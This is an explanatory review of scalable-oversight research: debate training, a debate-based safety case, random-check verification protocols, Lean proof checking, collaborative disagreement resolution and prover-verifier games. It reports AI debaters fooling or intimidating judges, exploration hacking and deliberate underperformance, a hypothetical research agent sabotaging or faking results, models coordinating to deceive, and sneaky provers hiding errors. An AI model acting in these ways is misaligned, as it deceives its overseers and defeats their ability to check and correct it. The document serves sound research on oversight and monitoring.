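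The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotional language. In the longer debates, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge. The solver still continued to improve, probably because training compared several solutions to the same problem. If the judge approves 5% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones, almost every solution loses, but right ones still score higher on average.

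The two experiments thus found different kinds of hacking. Kenton and colleagues' baseline judge accepted too many wrong solutions because Alice fooled it, and a critic helped with that. In the Qwen experiment, the critic fooled the judge into rejecting right ones. Several differences in the set-ups may have contributed:

- Kenton and colleagues capped their critic at 150 words or fewer. The other critic could write far more and, in the longer debates, had two turns.
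- The small judge was probably much easier to intimidate than the one Kenton and colleagues used.
- The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Some of the gain may have been skill in working within that limit. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and did not need to do this.

The published Qwen curves also come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence that this kind of hacking can happen than of how much accuracy debate adds. The researchers suggested penalising critics for false objections, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They did not know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or only lead to subtler tricks.

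### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first results on debate in 2026, imitated training without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In longer debates it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, which brought the total to about 52,500 model calls per question. A weaker model scored the debates. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if Alice drew several solutions at random and submitted the one that did best with the judge.

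If N solutions are ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, the best of n random draws is the solution ranked k with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The judge's favourite of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being selected in one draw and an 18% chance in ten. Increasing the number of draws, n, therefore selects more strongly for solutions from Alice that the judge prefers. The researchers could apply the same selection to Bob separately, by favouring critiques that lowered Alice's score.

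On programming problems without a critic, selecting Alice's solutions to convince the judge made her win more often but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critic reversed that loss, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, and longer debates raised it further. On formal mathematical proofs, adding a critic raised accuracy, but adding a rebuttal lowered it. Selecting Bob's most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to Alice's accuracy compared with using a critic who was simply told to criticise.

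This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with critics that didn't learn did no better than the baseline, or did worse. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Selecting among 50 solutions cannot produce a trick that the original model would almost never try, or spread a successful trick from one question to the next. Training did both, since impersonating the judge became nearly universal. A critic that never changes may be good enough against solutions the original model would write, but not against an Alice that has learned over thousands of problems what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the critic might begin to help once Alice has learned to exploit the untrained one. Its main results cover only 28 questions, and the effects of selecting critiques were too uncertain to rule out a small benefit.

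### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what debate training would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research for the company that built it and might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The agent works for about twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

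1. Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim depends on the setting. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. A run then contains one bad action on average. But the average would be the same if one run in a hundred contained 100 bad actions and the others none, so the company also has to show that the agent cannot concentrate its errors in a few runs. Resetting the data centre is meant to help, though Buhl and colleagues concede that separate runs of the same system might coordinate without communicating. For the third claim, they would keep running debates about the agent's actions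 and retraining it during use. None of the training experiments tested this, and Kenton and colleagues' plan to keep only Alice's answer would leave out these debates.

#### Whether the debaters are really trying

The first claim fails if a model engages in exploration hacking, which means avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Two copies of a model might both know a strong counterargument but never use it. The judge would then never hear it, and training would never reinforce it. The game would seem to have settled even though neither debater was playing its best. Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, but say that nobody yet knows how to obtain them. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If he still can't reduce her reward by much, she was probably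 playing well.

Kenton and colleagues have some evidence on whether the game settled, from matching each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Both debaters seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the run, and they showed no sign of cycling through strategies that each beat the one before. These results fit the first claim, but they would also fit a pair of debaters that had both overlooked a better strategy or were both withholding one.

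In other runs, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and in some of these they also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. Alice learned to ignore her instructions, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Bob kept inventing errors, the judge fell for them, and training did not correct this. Alice's recovery is encouraging, but the researchers say the test was mild, because a model with its own reasons for holding back might be harder to change. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training removed deliberate underperformance more slowly when judges were weaker or debates were longer. Debate can't correct two AIs that are already cooperating to deceive the judge. Kenton and colleagues assume that training begins before the model is misaligned enough to do that.

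#### Whether winning means being right

The second claim needs a small error rate, which the experiments are far from showing. Alice was still wrong on about a quarter of the problems after debate training, and on 23% after training on the correct answers. Most of these were presumably honest failures on hard mathematics, but the safety case counts any wrong answer as an error. The experiments show that debate can push a model in the right direction, but they don't establish an upper limit on how often it will be wrong.

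They also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, which repeatedly splits a claim into parts and requires that small errors in the parts do not overturn the whole. Kenton and colleagues used one critique and at most one rebuttal, and their debaters did not have to split claims. Guan and Hou trained debaters under prover-estimator rules and got poor results, but their model was too small for the results to be conclusive.

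The assumption about human input requires that people judge the final questions without large systematic errors, and that the AI model standing in for them during training predicts their judgments well. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. They leave questions of value out of their example and suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. The 2026 experiments tested neither requirement, because all the judges were AI models. They do show that a judge's error rate on ordinary arguments poorly predicts its error rate on arguments from debaters trained to persuade it. Evidence about human judges would therefore have to come from debates with trained debaters, and the detective-story arguments that exploited people's biases came from a model that had only been given instructions.

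Kenton and colleagues would have an AI rather than people judge the debates. People would write the rules, check samples of the results and revise the protocol. That makes large-scale training practical, but the AI judge's rule for what counts as evidence then replaces a person's.

Even perfect training would not solve the physician's problem, because the safety case, like the proofs, relies on a simulated person's judgments to settle each argument. If that person shared the physician's view of unexplained patterns, Alice would learn to say that the kidney drug probably doesn't work, and further training would not correct her.

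## Protocols built on agreed tests and on agreement between the AIs

Better-trained debaters are little help to a judge who won't accept their evidence, so some protocols start by having the participants seek agreement. The judge and the AI may agree on tests before the debate, or two AIs may work through their differences and report their conclusions to the judge.

### Passing enough checks

Zhang and colleagues explain a protocol with one AI and no opponent, using the example of an AI that has drawn up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser writes down every requirement the schedule must meet. Each session has to fit the times when its speakers and room are free, and sessions that share a speaker or a room can't overlap. She then picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the entries that bear on it, and compares them with the booking records. Suppose she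 picks the requirement that Lee's sessions can't overlap. The schedule has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, so she rejects it, whatever the AI says in its defence.

Passing a check is evidence because a schedule with a conflict might have failed it. If there are J requirements, a bad schedule breaks at least one, so it passes a random check with probability at most 1 − 1/J. Call this limit q. The organiser may also make mistakes. If she carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a bad schedule passes with probability at most

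q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

This assumes the worst, which is that she passes the schedule whenever she slips.

Her score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. She chooses beforehand what risk δ of accepting a false claim she will tolerate, and she accepts the schedule once the score reaches 1/δ. For a 5% risk, the score has to reach 20. She rejects the schedule at the first failed check or if she runs out of time, although running out of time doesn't show that the schedule is bad.

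Zhang and colleagues prove that the judge will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, no matter how a dishonest AI adapts its answers. When the claim is false, each check either multiplies the score by 1/q̄, with probability at most q̄, or sends it to zero, so on average the score doesn't grow. A score that starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average has, for example, at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The guarantee for true claims needs a cooperative AI. If the AI answers adequately with probability at least a in each round, a true claim survives n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

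Each extra check gives the organiser more protection against false claims, but also adds a chance that a mistake will lead her to reject a true one. Suppose a check catches a false claim half the time, the person performs it correctly 98% of the time, and the AI always answers adequately. Then q̄ is 0.51. The score is about 15 after four passes, which is too low, and about 29 after five, which is enough. A true claim is guaranteed at least a 90.4% chance of surviving five checks, but only 88.6% for six. If the organiser also wants to be sure of accepting at least 90% of true claims, only five checks will meet both requirements.

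Checks this good exist for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose an AI claims that the product of grids A and B is C. The person picks a random column t of zeros and ones and computes A(Bt) and Ct. This takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and if C has an error anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. In a worked example with 20-by-20 grids, Zhang and colleagues also find that running five checks is the only option that meets both targets. Multiplying the grids in full with the same effort narrowly misses, because the person would make a mistake about 6% of the time. But they assumed these reliabilities for illustration, and full multiplication would also meet both targets if it were less taxing than they supposed.

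Random checking works much less well for the schedule. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, a random check has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. An organiser who is right 90% of the time would need 332 passes in a row. If all her mistakes were seeing conflicts that weren't there, a good schedule would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting through. If she made no mistakes, she would do better to check each requirement once. She would probably want to follow up suspicious entries, but those questions have no known chance of exposing a conflict, so they add nothing to the score. If she drew a requirement at random in only a fifth of the rounds, she would need 1,663 rounds. Random checking saves work only when any one check is likely to expose a false claim, which is much the same restriction as the limit on fragility in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

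Nobody has tested the protocol on people. In the simulations that Zhang and colleagues report, a second language model took the person's place and questioned the first until it accepted an answer, without running prescribed checks or keeping a score. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right first answers without a change and 15% of its wrong ones, so acceptance was fairly good evidence that an answer was right. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so acceptance was, if anything, slight evidence that an answer was wrong.

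Before using the protocol, the organiser and the AI have to accept that the list of requirements settles the claim and that the booking records are correct. Someone also has to justify the figure for c. It must hold even against an AI that gives accurate answers but arranges them to make the comparison hard, so an average success rate is not enough.

The physician would struggle to find such a test for the kidney drug. She could ask to see the pattern at a randomly chosen hospital, but it would be there whether or not the drug worked, so a false claim would always pass and the score would stay at 1. A better test would check for the fault she suspects, that doctors gave the drug to healthier patients. If they did, those patients should also have had fewer lung infections, which the drug can't affect. Suppose the two groups would always have equal numbers of infections if the drug worked,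 and she and the system agree that they would have equal numbers at most 30% of the time if it didn't. If the numbers turn out equal, her estimate of the chance that the drug works should rise from 20% to at least 45%.

Repeating the test with skin infections wouldn't raise it by as much again. The 30% limit has to hold again after each pass, and a hidden difference between the groups that didn't show up in one kind of infection may well stay hidden in another. The organiser avoids this problem by making a new random draw each time. The limit must also cover every way the drug might fail to work, including those the physician hasn't thought of.

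### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematics comes closest to having a test that everyone accepts. The proof-checking language Lean first appeared in 2013, and according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks proofs that may come from an untrusted source (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). In the schedule protocol's terms, a single check is enough, because an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing and the check doesn't depend on a person who may be tired.

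In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude. No judge could read it, and no debate took place over it. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct, after several checking programs written in different languages had accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

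The communities also had to make sure that Alpöge had proved the right thing. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced this statement. Two independent programs then confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines matched it exactly. A sceptic therefore has to read only this one short statement, which people wrote before the proof existed.

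Few claims come with a statement that people have vetted in advance. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that in about 38 of some 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also comes with a Lean proof, but only of one counterexample. The papers add that there are infinitely many, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) distinguishes that broader claim from the one Lean checked.

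Both sides must accept the axioms, the checking programs and the translation of the claim into Lean before the check begins, as mathematicians mostly do. The physician's dispute is different because the hard question would be whether the premises are true. An AI could write a valid Lean proof that the drug has a 90% chance of working, starting from the premise that patterns this strong are right nine times in ten. The physician would still reject that premise after Lean accepted the proof.

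### Letting the AIs find their crux

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, have two AIs collaborate instead of competing. Two different models answer a multiple-choice question separately, and the protocol starts if they disagree. Each model reads the other's reasoning, lists every point on which they conflict, and says whose argument is stronger on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict. Jiang and colleagues want the models to find the crux, the sub-question on which the disagreement depends.

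One of their questions asks which intermediate result is correct in a puzzle where the player has to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. GPT-4o answered 6, and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. In the debate, GPT-4o defended its answer with 3 × 7 + 3 = 24. The crux is whether that calculation follows the rules, and anyone can see by counting that it uses only three of the four numbers. Both the collaborative exchange and the debate led the judge to the right answer here.

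Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time after a collaborative exchange and 49.2% after a debate in which each model had to defend its first answer. Picking one of the two answers at random would have scored 50%, so the debates didn't help these judges choose.

Other comparisons favour the method less. Judges who read arguments from the two models, with no exchange between them, were right 57.0% of the time. Always taking the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, although a judge would need to know which model was stronger. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking did slightly better together than Kimi alone (67.6% against 64.9%), but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse together than Claude alone (56.5% against 64.4%). For the second pair, collaboration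 beat debate only with the weakest judge. These are old models, and newer ones might be harder to talk out of a right answer.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had little effect on the outcome. The models ended in agreement on 607 questions, and the judge adopted their answer on 605 of them. Nearly all its wrong verdicts therefore came when one model started with the right answer and the other persuaded it to change. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. It happened on more than a third of the questions overall, and on about six in ten of the Humanity's Last Exam questions for GPT-4o and Claude.

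#### What an agreement is worth

Agreement between two AIs may add no evidence, just as agreement between Goldman's guru and his followers adds none. Jiang and colleagues give a similar case in one of their proofs. Two consultants know nothing, and the second copies the first one's guess. They always agree but are right only half the time, so a judge who could do better alone does worse by following them.

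GPT-4o behaved a little like those consultants. The shares that Jiang and colleagues report imply that it gave up a right answer in about 86% of the turns in which it held one, and a wrong answer in about 87%, so its changes of mind were almost no evidence of who was right. Kimi K2 Thinking did better, giving up right answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48%. Across the experiments, about 62% of verdicts were right, and almost all verdicts repeated a consensus. For a judge who starts undecided between the two answers, a consensus therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. This is some evidence, but much less than agreement between two experts seems to provide.

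Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say that a deceptive model would threaten both their protocol and debate. That seems too generous to their protocol, because in a debate the opponent at least gains by exposing a lie. They also used only fixed models. Training on this protocol could be dangerous, because rewarding the AIs for reaching agreement would encourage them to tell the same lies, which a zero-sum debate is meant to prevent.

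A judge who relies on this protocol must therefore assume that the models are honest and that they correct each other more often than they mislead each other. The models also need to share a standard of evidence, or they will never settle the crux of their disagreement. The physician's two copies of the system already agree about the drug, so they would have nothing to discuss.

Her crux is between her and the system. The protocol borrows from "double crux", a technique people use to resolve disagreements. She could try something similar with the system directly by asking what each of them would have to learn to change their estimate. They might both accept the record of unexplained patterns in trials of other drugs as a test.

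### Training for explanations a weaker checker can follow

Tests and cruxes are useful only if someone can check the AI's reasoning, and training can make that harder. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a model only for right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution got worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

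Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The researchers first train the verifier to recognise correct solutions to problems with known answers. They then reward the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role. They train the next verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat the cycle. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. People also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had judged them in training.

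A verifier a thousandth the size of the prover worked well, but one ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust. The game also produced a sneaky prover that was good at hiding mistakes. In a pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues warn had design flaws, people became worse at spotting its errors as training went on.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that legibility also reduced accuracy in the original experiment, from about 80% to 60%. They avoid this loss by using one model trained only to solve problems and another, a translator, that rewrites the solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. On similar problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover that did both jobs. Kim and Lee used small,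 old models and did not test whether people could check the translations more easily. A translation also need not show how the solver actually found its answer, which matters wherever an omitted fact could overturn the argument.

More capable models may need such training more. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) gave weaker models parts of the reasoning of 12 stronger ones and measured how much this helped them finish the task. Reasoning from the highest-performing models was among the least helpful.

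The main weakness of these games for scalable oversight is that they need answers everyone already accepts. Everyone also has to accept that the small verifier is fooled by roughly the same things as a person. On questions nobody can check, developers would have to hope that the system would still explain itself clearly, which Kirchner and colleagues did not study. The physician might accept a system that had learned to explain itself on drugs whose effects trials had already settled. But Kirchner and colleagues point out that some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how a person recognises a face. If the system's 90% comes from knowledge of that kind, training it to be convincing could give her an explanation that has little to do with why the drug probably works.
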